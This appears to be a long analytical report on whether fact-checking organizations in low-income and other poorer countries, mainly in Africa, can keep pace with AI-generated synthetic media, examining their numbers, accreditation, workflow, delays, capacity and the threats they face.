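# Can fact-checkers in low-income countries keep pace with synthetic media?

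## Who the fact-checkers are and what keeping pace would mean

Fact-checking organizations test public claims against evidence and publish the result with their sources. The claims come from politicians' speeches, Facebook posts, videos forwarded on WhatsApp and rumours about vaccines. Fact-checking is young as a separate trade. The Reporters' Lab at Duke University, which has tracked it since 2014, found about 180 active projects at the end of 2016 and well over twice that number this year (Ryan 2026, *2026 census*). In Africa and other poorer regions the organizations are few and mostly small, and they depend largely on grants and on payments from Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. AI has made convincing false images, voices and videos cheap to produce. Whether fact-checkers in these regions can keep up depends on how many there are, where they work, and what "keeping up" requires.

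### What separates fact-checking from its neighbours

allAfrica's *What Gets Fact-Checked?* (2026), an analysis by Chikezie Uzuegbunam and two co-authors, defines fact-checkers as people whose job is to track claims, test them and tell the public what is true. By the time they start, the claim is already out. A magazine's fact-checker does something else, going through the magazine's own articles before they go to print. The Arab Fact-Checkers Network promotes both kinds of work and keeps them apart as "post-publication" and "editorial" fact-checking. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which accredits fact-checkers worldwide, admits only organizations that check claims already in public. In early 2018 it rejected an applicant that had sent in its in-house editing policy, and the IFCN's *What you should know before applying* warns other newsrooms off the same mistake.

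Content moderators work for a platform or its contractor and apply the platform's rules. They can delete posts or suspend accounts, often for reasons unrelated to truth, whereas fact-checkers can only publish their findings. Even in Meta's fact-checking program, which pays outside organizations to rate posts, Meta decides what happens to a post after it is rated. Critics conflate the two jobs, which is why the IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, told the field's annual conference in June that "fact-checking is not censorship" (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

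Some government offices also announce which stories are "fake news". Some of what they publish is accurate, but a government is involved in many of the disputes it would be judging and has an interest in denying true stories that embarrass it. The IFCN therefore refuses any organization whose editorial work is controlled by a state, a political party or a politician. State funding does not disqualify an applicant if an assessor finds a clear separation between the funder and the editors.

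Anyone can call themselves a fact-checker. In November 2024, a body calling itself the Global Fact-checking Network published its *Code of Responsible Fact-checking* in Moscow. Any blogger, media outlet or member of the public who shares its principles may sign. Signing commits them to those principles, but it is not evidence that anyone has reviewed their work.

### What accreditation requires

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) belongs to the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit in Florida. Its *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires an applicant to be a legally registered organization that regularly publishes non-partisan reports on public claims. An independent assessor measures the applicant against 31 criteria under five principles: non-partisanship, openness about sources, openness about funding, openness about method, and honest corrections. An organization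 that the IFCN has accredited, called a signatory, must check each key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. It must give enough detail for readers to repeat the work. If it is independent, it must list every funder that supplies 5% or more of its revenue. It must also choose claims mainly by their reach and importance, which leaves a good deal to its own judgment.

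The IFCN's *Application process for the IFCN code of principles* requires a $200 fee, a review by an outside assessor with knowledge of the region, and at least six favourable votes from the advisory board. Signatories repeat the process every year. When the IFCN revised its code for 2020, Poynter announced that applicants would need to have published at least one fact-check a week on average for six months, or for twelve months in countries that already had five signatories.

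The IFCN set a low bar of one fact-check a week because it wanted applicants from countries that had none. If every African signatory published at exactly that rate, the continent would get fewer than a thousand accredited fact-checks a year.

### How many there are

Ryan counted 437 active projects on June 1, 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. During 2025, ten projects opened and more than 30 stopped posting, as platforms and donors cut back. The total fell by another four in the first five months of 2026. Africa lost a handful of projects, about the same as the other large regions. The decline was small, about 4% in a year, but if the number of projects stays flat or shrinks slightly, fact-checkers can keep up with a growing supply of false claims only if each organization does more.

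A "project" in the Duke count may be a newspaper column or an organization with staff in many countries, so the count is a poor guide to capacity. The African tallies have the same weakness, and they also overlap. In *Africa's fact-checkers push ahead as platforms pull back*, Nyariki (2025) reported 18 IFCN signatories on the continent in October 2025, nearly double the number less than five years earlier and one more than in North America. He also reported that the Africa Facts network, a looser continental association, had 59 member organizations. By August 2026 it had 58, in more than 30 countries, according to an Africa Check announcement carried by allAfrica, *Africa's Premier Information Integrity Summit to Take Place in Nairobi* (2026).

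*The State of Fact-Checking in West Africa* (allAfrica, 2026) summarizes a study by the Media Foundation for West Africa, a press-freedom group in Accra. The researchers found 44 fact-checking organizations in the region, 38 working in one country and six across borders. Nigeria, with well over 200 million people, had six of the national ones, and Ghana had five. The researchers also found that much of the work depends on short-term donor money that arrives for elections, and that activity often drops afterward.

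A few organizations recur in the African evidence. Africa Check, in Johannesburg, describes itself as the continent's first independent fact-checking organization and runs the yearly Africa Facts summit. PesaCheck, part of the civic-technology group Code for Africa, is the largest, with local teams in nearly 20 countries. Dubawa began in Nigeria in 2018 and trains journalists across West Africa. *Fighting fake news with AI* (Ismail, 2026) describes the software tools that the think-tank behind Dubawa has built for newsrooms and the public. The French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) has fact-checkers alongside its reporters in several African countries.

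### The annual survey and its limits

Most of what we know about fact-checkers' funding, staff and working conditions comes from one yearly questionnaire, which the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) uses for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report*. For the latest edition, the IFCN surveyed all its signatories between February 3 and 15, 2026, about their work in 2025. It received answers from 141 organizations in 71 countries, or 77.5% of signatories, which implies about 182 signatories. Most questions had 137 respondents. More than a third of the respondents had five or fewer full-time employees, and 61.7% had ten or fewer.

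The response rate is good and no better source exists, but the sample is skewed in ways that matter here. It leaves out every organization without accreditation, including most Africa Facts members. It also leaves out organizations that closed before February 2026, so it probably understates how bad 2025 was. A team of three counts as much as a team of forty. The answers are self-reported, and changes in the wording of several questions make comparisons with 2024 less reliable. Most importantly, the IFCN published no separate figures for Africa or for any income group. If all 18 African signatories of October 2025 replied, they made up about 13% of the sample. The survey figures therefore describe accredited fact-checkers worldwide, and a team in Juba may be much worse off than the average.

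### Which countries are low-income

Each July the World Bank sorts economies into four groups by national income per person. The lowest group now includes those with $1,175 or less per person in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). The list used until June 2026 had 25 members, including Liberia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DR Congo) and South Sudan. Only Togo left the group in the update that followed, mainly because a new census reduced its estimated population by 11.7%, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

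Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal are lower-middle-income countries, and South Africa is upper-middle-income. So Africa Check's headquarters, Dubawa's origins and much of the research on African fact-checking are outside the low-income group. In this report, "poorer countries" covers both low-income and lower-middle-income countries, while "low-income" means only the lowest group.

Fact-checkers exist in that lowest group. DR Congo has Eleza Fact, an IFCN signatory, and Thibitisha Fact, which began publishing in early 2025. South Sudan has 211 Check, also a signatory, and The ClarityDesk, which started in June 2025. Fact-Check Congo, whose founder fled after threats, worked in the neighbouring Republic of the Congo, a lower-middle-income country. The evidence for Liberia is older and thinner. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Reuters Institute's *How a Nigerian nonprofit is teaching fact-checking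 to journalists from West Africa* described fact-checking as a new discipline there and reported that most journalists lacked the skills and that Dubawa supplied some of the training.

Conditions in these places are fundamentally different from those in Nairobi or Lagos. Nyariki reported that Jibi Moses of The ClarityDesk, speaking at the 2025 Africa Facts summit in Dakar, described trying to verify claims during internet blackouts. Charles Lotara of 211 Check told Nyariki that his team may have to check claims from both the army's side and its armed opponents in a single day, with no room for a mistake.

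### Four measures of keeping pace

Synthetic media means images, audio, video or text that someone has made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't. Plenty of false material is neither. Uzuegbunam and his co-authors give the example of an old video of violence, stripped of its date and place, that people share as breaking news. Fact-checkers can expose a recycled video by searching for the original, but this doesn't work on a newly generated video because no original exists.

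Four measures describe how well fact-checkers are keeping pace with synthetic media. *Throughput* is the number of fact-checks an organization completes in a given time. *Coverage* is the share of claims worth checking that somebody checks. *Delay* is the time from a claim's first appearance to the published fact-check. *Reach* is the share of people exposed to the claim who also see the correction.

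Throughput, coverage and reach are linked by simple arithmetic. If N new claims worth checking appear in a month and fact-checkers check T of them, coverage is T/N. If AI doubles N while T stays the same, coverage halves. Reach, R, is the share of exposures to checked claims that are later followed by a correction. If the checked claims have audiences of average size, corrections follow about T/N × R of all exposures to false claims. With invented figures of 30% coverage and 20% reach, that is 6%, and doubling either throughput or reach raises it to 12%. Faster tools therefore achieve little for an organization that publishes on a website few people visit.

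Delay determines how much harm a fact-check can still prevent. If a false audio clip reaches most of its listeners in two days and the fact-check appears on the fifth, it can correct false beliefs but cannot prevent many of them. If the clip circulates on the eve of a vote, the fact-check may do neither before people vote.

Fact-checkers keep pace if their coverage and reach do not fall, and their delay does not grow, as false claims multiply. This standard is relative, so they can meet it while performing very poorly. An oversight layer is an independent institution that catches false public claims often and early enough to limit their harm. It must meet a different absolute standard on each measure.

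Throughput has to be steady as well as high. Organizations that hire staff for an election and then shrink leave epidemics and scams nearly unwatched between elections. Fact-checkers also have to publish before a claim does its damage, which can take hours in a panic or months for a slow rumour about a vaccine. Working quickly makes accuracy harder, because the second source that the IFCN code requires takes time to find. In South Sudan, a wrong verdict could endanger the team.

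Keeping pace doesn't require fact-checkers to check every claim. A tax authority audits a small fraction of returns and still keeps most people fairly honest, and fact-checkers might similarly restrain politicians who dislike public embarrassment. This deterrent seems much weaker for synthetic media, where the maker is often anonymous and loses nothing when a fact-checker exposes the fake. Fact-checkers therefore need to check more of the fakes themselves, at least those with large audiences or dangerous consequences.

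Corrections have to reach the people who saw or heard the claim, in their language and through the channels they use. D+C's *Six key takeaways from the Africa Facts Summit 2026* (2026) reports that news in Goma, in eastern DR Congo, travels mainly through WhatsApp groups and markets. A correction on a website will miss most of that audience. In the IFCN survey, 62% of organizations said that their audience grew in 2025, but the new readers may never have seen the false claims.

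Researchers can calculate throughput and delay from an organization's archive and estimate reach with surveys or platform data. Nobody measures coverage directly, because nobody knows N, the number of claims worth checking. Counting them would require a record of what circulates on public platforms, in private message groups, on local radio and in conversation, in every language of the country. Platforms hold part of that record, and no one holds the rest. Even with a full record, reasonable people would disagree about which claims deserve a check. The nearest substitute in the IFCN survey is the share of organizations that checked anything on a given topic. For climate science, that share fell from 75.2% in 2024 to 55.5% in 2025, which suggests that fact-checkers are checking claims on a narrower range of topics. But an organization that checked one climate claim in the year counts the same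 as one that checked two hundred, and the figure leaves out claims that neither of them saw.

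## How a fact-check is made, and how long it takes

Before a fact-check is published, somebody has to notice the claim, work out exactly what it means, find evidence, wait for the people involved to reply and get a draft past an editor. More money can speed up the work by paying for extra researchers, but it won't make a ministry reply sooner.

PesaCheck describes its procedure in five steps: identify the claim, find data, authenticate the data, verify the claim and publish the findings. It applies the same rules in Mali, Niger and the Central African Republic as in Kenya. The time the steps take depends a good deal on the country.

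### Noticing the claim

PesaCheck's staff follow speeches, newspapers, broadcasts, party websites and social media, and use software that tracks which posts are spreading. The public can also send them claims to check through an online form or a WhatsApp tip line.

Fact-checkers can lose the software they rely on. PesaCheck lists CrowdTangle among its tools, a Meta product that showed which public posts were gaining attention, but Meta closed it in August 2024. iVerify, a fact-checking project of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), had also relied on it, according to *Comparing Fact-checking Efforts across Five Countries in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Tsetsura, Adesina and Aderemi, 2026). CrowdTangle never covered private WhatsApp groups, where much of the false material in these countries circulates.

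*To Save Elections From Disinformation, Fact-Checking Is Only the First Response* (2023), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, argues that international teams and fact-checkers in capital cities struggle to track false claims in local languages and take longer to correct them. Claims also move between media. Around Kenya's repeat presidential election in 2017, a parody of the polling firm Ipsos's website carried a fake opinion poll, which a popular radio station reported as real, according to The Star's *Fact-checking Kenya's repeat presidential election* (2017). Listeners had no link to click on, and a fact-checking team that watches only social media would find such a claim late or not at all.

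Some evidence on this first part of the delay comes from outside Africa. *Specious Sites* (2023) tracked stories across unreliable news websites and matched them with published fact-checks. Many of the stories had circulated for a long time before anyone checked them, and the check often came near the story's peak. Part of this delay can be deliberate, since a claim that only fifty people have seen may die out on its own, and a correction might spread it. Websites are much easier to follow than WhatsApp groups, so the wait in Lagos or Kinshasa may well be longer.

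### Pinning it down

PesaCheck limits each fact-check to one statement, or a few closely related ones, which it quotes word for word. It doesn't check opinions or predictions. Politicians' speeches seldom fit these rules, so someone has to split each speech into statements that can be checked.

In *'Saving Face' and the Subsidy That Disappeared*, written for Africa Check, Shiundu, Juma and Bwire (2023) examined five claims that Rigathi Gachagua, then Kenya's deputy president, made in a media interview on March 12, 2023. One was that millers who had sold subsidized maize flour had received only KSh1.7 billion of the KSh4 billion that the treasury released, and that somebody had stolen the rest. The fact-checkers rated the claim about the unpaid money "mostly correct." They could not test the accusation of theft because a parliamentary committee was still investigating, so they left it open.

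A fact-checker first looks for an earlier check of the same claim. *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), an interview study that included the charity Full Fact, reports that British fact-checkers described starting this way. Finding an old check can reduce a day's work to an hour. Organizations that have published for a decade have a large archive to search, but a team that started last year in Juba or Goma has almost none of its own.

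### Finding the evidence

PesaCheck tells its staff to go to the original document. A newspaper story about the budget isn't enough if they can get the budget. Every source they cite goes into an online archive, so readers can still find it if a ministry takes the page down.

Gachagua had also said that the deputy president's office once had a budget of KSh4 billion (about $31 million at the time), which officials of the previous government then cut. Shiundu went through budget estimates, spending laws and expenditure reports for four financial years. The office's budget had fallen from KSh2.68 billion to KSh1.5 billion, but no document put it anywhere near KSh4 billion, so he rated the claim "exaggerated". The records he had were incomplete, however. Actual spending had been higher than the spending laws allowed because parliament had passed supplementary laws, which Africa Check couldn't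 find in public.

Kenya publishes a lot of data for a poorer country, so fact-checkers there can usually start from an official figure. The governments of Ethiopia and Sudan restrict public data, according to allAfrica's *Behind the Facts 2025*. Fact-checkers at Ethiopia Check and Beam Reports have to investigate claims that one official table would settle in Kenya, using international datasets, local contacts, satellite images and geolocation (matching landmarks in a picture to a place on the map).

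Missing data also slows fact-checkers in the better-off countries. A PesaCheck editor in Kenya said in IJNet's *PesaCheck offers guidance for building a fact-checking culture where none exists* that her team hit "roadblocks where the data is not available". She turned to two larger partners, Code for Africa and the International Budget Partnership, for the data. In the IFCN's survey of signatories, 19% named access to reliable data or sources among their biggest challenges of 2025. That figure probably understates the problem, because respondents could choose only three challenges and 89.1% chose funding as one of them.

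Fact-checkers may stop seeking evidence where it is hardest to get. For *An Exploratory Study of Fact-Checking Practices in Conflict and Authoritarian Contexts*, Badji, Orgeret and Mutsvairo (2024) held group discussions with ten people from the field in Ethiopia and ten fact-checkers in Mali. Participants in both countries had trouble reaching reliable sources and feared the authorities, and those in Mali avoided military topics. They had shifted from checking leaders' statements toward debunking viral posts. The sample is small, and poverty can't explain all of these difficulties because war and repression account for part of them.

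Fact-checkers need less from officials when they check viral posts. Matanji, Tully and colleagues (2024), in *Media Literacy and Fact-checking as Proactive and Reactive Responses to Misinformation*, interviewed 42 journalists, fact-checkers and policy people in Kenya and Senegal, who often mentioned reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture online. Sometimes fact-checkers need only look closely at a post, which they can do from a laptop without phoning anyone. Africa Center's *Africa Check Sorting Facts from Fakes* describes a video, with 189,000 views, that appeared to show foreigners jumping from a burning building in Johannesburg to escape a mob. The signs on the building were in none of South Africa's official languages. The fire had happened in Gujarat, India, and the crowd below was trying to help.

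### Waiting for replies

PesaCheck gives the subject of a fact-check a reasonable opportunity to respond, and most claims about government also need an answer from an office that holds the figures. Fact-checkers have to wait for these replies.

The Gachagua check went fairly well. His head of communications explained what he had meant. The association of large millers also replied, and raised its figure for what its members had received from KSh1.7 billion to KSh1.9 billion because two more companies had joined. The head of the smaller millers' association agreed that there was a gap between what the government paid and what millers received, but he wouldn't say how large it was or how many of his members had received money. Africa Check had three writers on the story, and press officers in Kenya answer the phone, but it was still collecting figures on March 16, four days after the interview.

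When nobody answers, the fact-checker can publish on the documents alone, keep waiting or drop the claim. Unnamed sources don't solve the problem at PesaCheck, which treats what they say as background and requires other evidence for it. The rule is sensible anywhere, but it hinders fact-checkers most in places like Mali, where civil servants who give their names may face worse than losing their jobs.

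Fact-checkers also call experts. To test Gachagua's claim that there was no maize to buy anywhere in the world, Africa Check went to a South African agricultural economist, who directed it to American data on world stocks, about 306 million tonnes in early March. So even a Kenyan team had to go abroad for a specialist on Kenya's staple food. British fact-checkers also had trouble finding experts whenever a new subject came up, and they worried about bias from going back to the same ones every time. In a country with only two epidemiologists, both employed by the health ministry, a fact-checker would be unable to avoid that risk.

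### Editing, rating and publishing

At PesaCheck, a draft goes through a copy desk, which checks facts and grammar, and then to the managing editor, who signs off every fact-check. The copy desk works in several languages, including French, Amharic and Kiswahili. The managing editor and the chief copy editor are in Kenya, while many of the researchers are in Francophone countries, so a draft from Bamako may go through editors in another country and another language before it is published. Each stage catches mistakes but also adds waiting time.

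The editors choose one of eight labels, including "False", "Partly False", "Missing Context" and "Inconclusive". They ask whether someone could read the claim another way and whether the rating matches those they gave in similar cases. Choosing a label takes judgment as well as evidence. Matanji and colleagues recount that Africa Check reviewed twelve claims President William Ruto made to journalists about his budget and found four correct, six incorrect, one exaggerated and one unproven. If an editor confused "exaggerated" with "unproven", the president's office would have good grounds to complain.

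Teams can speed up the whole process for a short time. For the 2017 repeat election in Kenya, PesaCheck, Code for Kenya and a group of election observers worked together to verify claims in real time for 72 hours from October 26, according to IJNet's *Fact-checking Kenya's repeat presidential election*. Six university students did the verifying. This was possible mostly because the observers' network and shared software were ready before the polls opened.

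### The timing trap in Kenya, 2022

By the August 2022 election, Kenya had one of the strongest fact-checking networks on the continent. It had developed after the disputed 2007 election, when rumours helped drive violence that killed more than 1,200 people. Africa Check, PesaCheck, several newsrooms and a network of community radio stations formed a coalition for the 2022 vote, with Meta and Twitter as partners. False claims still spread widely during the campaign. In a survey shortly before polling day, 60% of Kenyans said they had come across election information they suspected was false.

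For *The timing trap* (2026), Michael Asiedu, a political scientist at the University of St. Gallen, interviewed practitioners and analyzed about 150 fact-checks from the campaign. He argues that fact-checkers are caught between three pressures. False claims spread faster than anyone can check them. Careful checking is slow because the steps that make a verdict trustworthy take time. And in a polarized race, people judge a correction by which side it seems to help. Fact-checkers told him they were accused of bias whichever claim they checked. The trap is that false claims peak when checking is slowest and people are least willing to listen.

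His clearest example, from The Conversation's *How Kenya's election misinformation spreads faster than facts* (2026), is a forged notice on the electoral commission's letterhead that announced 6,000 new polling stations in areas that favoured one candidate. The notice began to spread on WhatsApp and Twitter on July 14, 2022. Africa Check published its correction on July 18, by which time people had shared the notice thousands of times.

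Four days is slow for this claim, because one institution could settle it with one sentence. July 14 was a Thursday and July 18 a Monday, so offices closing for the weekend may account for as much of the delay as careful checking does. The correction still came out 22 days before the August 9 vote. Whether it did any good depended on how many of the people who had seen the forgery also saw the correction before voting, so the example is better evidence of weak reach than of a missed deadline.

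How much a four-day delay matters depends on how quickly the claim stops spreading. Suppose that the number of people newly exposed to a claim halves every day (an invented rate). After four days, about 94% of all the exposure it will ever get has happened, so the fact-check comes in time for only the last 6%. If new exposure halves every week instead, only about a third has happened by day four, so the same fact-check comes in time for the other two-thirds.

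Some apparent slowness in fact-checking comes from projects starting late. GPPi found that donors often fund fact-checking projects only a few months before a vote, so the teams spend the campaign getting known, while the people spreading false claims have been active since the last election. In its own assessment of iVerify, UNDP said that journalists and civic groups barely knew about the project because the set-up period was short. Asiedu's remedies include coalitions that stay together between elections and explainers published before voting begins. Fact-checkers can explain how officials count votes, for example, before anyone makes a false claim about the count.

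### Does the trap loosen where nobody disputes the result?

Asiedu argues that the trap is worst where disinformation is well organized, politics is polarized and people distrust institutions. He offers Ghana's 2024 election as a milder case, because a fact-checking coalition was in place before polling day and the losing candidate conceded quickly. Under his framework, delay should do much less harm when nobody contests the count.

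I find half of this convincing in principle, and the evidence for all of it thin.

The prediction is plausible for claims about the count. Once the loser has conceded, a forged results sheet can do little harm, and a correction is no less useful on the third day than on the first. The prediction is much less plausible for claims that spread before the vote. Kenya's forged notice appeared almost four weeks before polling day. A similar forgery in Ghana could have spread just as fast and misled just as many voters, whether or not the loser later conceded. Fact-checkers also cannot plan around a concession, because they learn of it only when the campaign is over.

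Ghana also can't serve as a test, because it differed from Kenya in several ways at once. The coalition may have helped, or the result may have been clear enough that nobody saw much point in lying about it. The influence may even have run the other way, with fewer false claims during the campaign making it easier to concede. Separating these explanations would require measuring the delay and audience of fact-checks in pairs of otherwise similar elections. Liberia and Sierra Leone would make a reasonable pair, because both are low-income countries that voted in 2023 and iVerify worked in both. Liberia's president conceded before the count was complete, while Sierra Leone's main opposition party rejected the result.

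The Kenyan half of the argument has a related weakness. Asiedu calls Kenya a "least-likely case", meaning a place where his theory was least likely to hold. He reasons that if well-equipped fact-checkers fall into the trap, poorly equipped ones surely will too. That works for money and staff, but he also describes Kenya in 2022 as close to the worst case for organized disinformation, polarization and distrust. Fewer than 250,000 votes out of more than 14 million decided the race, and four election commissioners publicly disowned the result. Those conditions made the trap very likely, so the study can't rule out that a poor country with a calm election would do better than Kenya did. It does show convincingly that money and a good network are not enough on their own.

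### Staff and output

Most teams are much smaller than Kenya's coalition. Most accredited organizations have ten or fewer full-time employees, who can include editors, managers and video producers as well as people who check claims. In the IFCN survey, 38.3% of organizations reported cutting full-time staff in 2025 and 23.4% reported adding some. A year earlier, 42.6% had grown and 14.9% had shrunk. Yet the share of teams with ten or fewer people fell in the same year, from 73.7% to 61.7%, most likely because a different set of organizations answered or some of the smallest had closed. Africa Check, one of the larger African organizations, has told its newsletter readers that shrinking funds affect how much work it can take on.

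The best global measure of fact-checkers' output is a count of articles tagged with ClaimReview, which many fact-checkers add so that search engines and apps can recognize their work. Ryan (2025), in *2025 census*, counted about 40,500 tagged articles in the first five months of 2024 and about 38,000 in the same months of 2025, a fall of about 6%. Her 2026 census counts projects but not articles, so this is still the latest change available. The number of projects had fallen by only about 2%, which suggests that the average project published a little less. National elections in India and South Africa in the spring of 2024 may explain part of the difference between the two years. The count also falls when fact-checkers stop adding the tag, even if they publish as much as before.

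Ryan counted 443 projects in 2025. If the 38,000 articles were spread evenly across them, each project would have published about four a week over the five months. Many projects don't use the tag, so the average for those that do must be higher.

Output per person is easier to work out for AFP, which reports both its staff and its total. In 2025, its 126 fact-checking journalists published 6,855 fact-checks, about 54 each, or roughly one a week. AFP is a rich international agency with 43 bureaus to draw on. If it counts translations separately, the number of original investigations is lower.

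iVerify publishes far fewer fact-checks than AFP. Tsetsura and colleagues collected 1,093 fact-checking articles from its sites in DR Congo, Liberia, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Zambia, covering 2021 to 2025. AFP publishes that many in about two months. Three of the five countries are low-income, and in some of them the work ended soon after the election that prompted it.

The cost per check can only be estimated roughly. According to PesaCheck's *Funding*, PesaCheck's income of $175,780 in the year to June 2019 paid for 11 researchers, fact-checkers and editors in three East African cities, or about $16,000 per person. If each of them had produced fact-checks at AFP's rate, a check would have cost about $300. At three a week, it would have cost a little over $100. This estimate combines an old East African budget with a recent global work rate, so it gives only the order of magnitude. At these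 costs, a team that wants to publish thousands of checks a year would need several hundred thousand dollars, and 74.5% of the organizations in the IFCN survey had budgets under $500,000.

### The arithmetic of a permanent backlog

Coverage follows from a team's size and pace:

coverage = (checkers × checks per person per week) ÷ claims worth checking per week

In an invented example, a team's 8 checkers each complete 3 checks a week, for a total of 24. If 120 claims worth checking appear in the country each week, the team's coverage is 24 ÷ 120, or 20%.

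The example assumes more capacity than many fact-checking organizations have. Many accredited organizations have five or fewer full-time employees in total, while the example has 8 people who only check claims. At three checks per person in a forty-hour week, each check gets about 13 hours, including the calls. At AFP's rate of about one check per person a week, the same 8 people would complete 8 checks and cover 7% of the claims. If the team kept its original pace but lost two people, it would complete 18 checks and cover 15%. The figure of 120 claims is the least certain of the example's three figures, since nobody counts them.

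The formula also applies only when the checkers are the bottleneck. If one managing editor has to approve every check and can handle only 15 a week, the team publishes 15, and a ninth checker would lengthen the editor's queue. Adding up the output of several organizations can overstate how many claims they cover, because two of them may check the same viral video. Nigerian fact-checkers formed a consortium before the 2023 election partly to avoid this duplication. Without it, the same staff could cover more claims, in more languages and more parts of the country.

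Teams can work through a temporary backlog. If 40 claims a week appear during a four-week campaign and a team can check 24, it finishes the campaign 64 claims behind. If the flow then drops to 8 new claims a week, the team can clear 16 claims from the backlog each week and catch up in four weeks. It would check every claim, though some checks would come too late to matter.

With 120 claims a week and room for 24, the team falls behind by 96 every week. If it worked through the claims in order of arrival, 960 would be waiting by week ten, and a new claim would wait 40 weeks. After a year the wait would be about four years. Correcting a rumour about polling stations is useless four years later, so the team has to drop 96 claims a week for good. Even if software or practice doubled everyone's pace to 6 checks a week, the team would still drop 72. It would need 40 checkers at the original pace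 to check every claim.

So the team's editors decide, in effect, which four claims in five will never get an answer. Checking 20% of claims can still address more than 20% of the harm, because a few claims usually draw most of the audience. If the 24 that the team picks include those, it will have checked far more than a fifth of the false material that people see.

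## Which claims get checked and which do not

Editors who can answer only one claim in five will check one if somebody on the team notices it, if evidence exists to test it, if publishing seems safe, and if the work fits what a funder pays for. The chances of meeting these conditions multiply. To take invented figures, suppose a team has an 80% chance of noticing a fake video on Facebook, a 90% chance of finding the evidence and a 90% chance of judging it safe to publish. It will check about 65% of such videos. For a minister's false statement about the army on a local radio station, the same chances might be 10%, 40% and 25%, so the team would check 1% of such statements. Such a team could have decent coverage overall and almost never check what ministers say about the army.

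### How fact-checkers say they choose

South Sudan's 211 Check lists five things its staff consider: how fast a claim is spreading, how likely it is to cause harm, how easily people would believe it, how well established sources support it, and whether public evidence exists to test it. The list has no weights, so an editor has to decide whether a viral hoax comes before a dangerous rumour in one village. Dubawa's *Our Fact-Check Process* (2026) puts checkability first. Kenya's Piga Firimbi, which belongs to the newsroom Africa Uncensored, expects each article to justify the choice of claim.

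The rule that fact-checkers should choose claims they can check is sensible, but it protects the most secretive governments most. If a government publishes no spending records, for example, fact-checkers cannot check its claims about spending.

Fact-checkers who choose claims by how widely they spread can also miss harmful ones. Antonio Cascais of Deutsche Welle reports, in allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), that a rumour spread in one Ghanaian community that anyone who saw a certain ghost would die. Some people stopped going out at night, and others were afraid to go to their fields. A fact-checking team in Accra might never see such a rumour online, and no document could prove or disprove it.

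Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, proposes a way to put harm first. The founder of Africa Check, he studied 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading, and compared those that contributed to real damage, such as illness, violence or economic loss, with similar ones that did not. Fact-checkers who use his model ask three questions in order:

1. Would someone who believed the claim misunderstand something that matters? Naming the wrong winner of an election counts, but getting the model of a crashed plane wrong usually doesn't.
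2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? One believer was enough for the attack on a Washington pizza restaurant in 2016, while a boycott that hurts a large company takes thousands.
3. Are those believers able to act on it, and do they want to?

The second question doesn't apply to some claims, because they do damage even if nobody believes them. For example, a false headline can spread a computer virus as clickbait.

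Fact-checkers in Africa, Europe and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024, and American researchers who studied the first trial concluded that it can help direct limited resources to the most urgent claims. Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that it is hard to get different people to apply it consistently, and he wants outside researchers to compare its forecasts with what happened. The evidence behind the model also leaves out any harm from claims that nobody checked, because fact-checkers had already chosen all 250 claims in it.

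### Staying away from the government

211 Check's five criteria don't include danger to the person doing the checking. In interviews, fact-checkers bring it up readily.

Tatchou, Uzuegbunam and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checkers’ Perceptions of Their Roles and Challenges*, spoke to 19 fact-checkers between January and August 2025, five each in Cameroon, Kenya and Nigeria and four in South Africa. They chose the countries to cover a range of political systems, from Cameroon, which is formally a democracy but has an authoritarian government, to South Africa, where the constitution protects press freedom and the authorities generally respect it.

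The Cameroonian fact-checkers said they mostly kept out of politics. "We avoid fact-checking government authorities," one said, according to the researchers' summary on allAfrica. They checked rumours about fires, road accidents, armed robberies and footballers instead. Even that was difficult, because officials rarely cooperated and eyewitnesses were often too frightened to speak.

Kenyan fact-checkers described a much larger job, which included settling public disputes about facts, holding leaders to account and guiding people through an overload of online information. They also reported harassment and said many politicians ignored their questions. In Nigeria, newer fact-checkers and those in newsrooms tended to treat checking as one task within journalism, and one still identified as "primarily a journalist". Senior fact-checkers there thought the job also included teaching the public,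 tracking how false stories develop over the years and preventing harm.

Nineteen interviews can show how experienced people reason about their work, but not how common self-censorship is. The Cameroonian admissions are believable because fact-checkers gain nothing by confessing to it. With about five people per country, though, one different recruit could change the findings, and the researchers say they didn't set out to measure how widespread any view was. The interviews also can't isolate the effect of politics, since the four countries differ in wealth, languages and the age of their fact-checking organizations. A better test would be to count how many published checks in each country concern a serving official, which could be done fairly cheaply because the archives are public.

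None of the four countries is low-income. Mali is, and Badji and colleagues found the same fear there. One Malian fact-checker said the team sometimes ignored information it could prove false, because its safety came first. Three others put more blame on poor access to sources. Both explanations are probably true, and in either case a minister's claim goes unchecked.

### Threats, lawsuits and "false news" laws

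In the IFCN survey of signatories worldwide, 29.2% of organizations said government authorities had pressured, restricted or interfered with them in 2025. The share that had faced legal action over their journalism was 20.4%, up from 16.4% a year earlier. Harassment or threats affected 65%, down from 78%, but 24.1% said harassment had become more frequent. Some organizations had altered bylines or paused coverage because of it.

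These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of freedom because the survey has no question about claims that fact-checkers left alone out of fear. A Cameroonian team that checks only claims about accidents and footballers could truthfully report no government interference, while a Kenyan team that checks the president every week might report a lot.

Rosie Pioth, who founded Fact-Check Congo in the Republic of the Congo, received death threats over ordinary reporting rather than a fact-check. On July 17, 2025, she published an article on the anniversary of the 1982 bombing of Brazzaville's airport, which killed nine people, and said that she would investigate further. The threats began the next day, according to *Congo journalist Rosie Pioth sent death threats for anniversary report* (2025), by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom group. One message gave her husband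 72 hours to stop her publishing. She went into hiding and later left the country and her family. Ryan quotes her as saying in January that she was safe but facing "significant material and administrative hardship". Threats over a single article can drive out the founder of a small organization.

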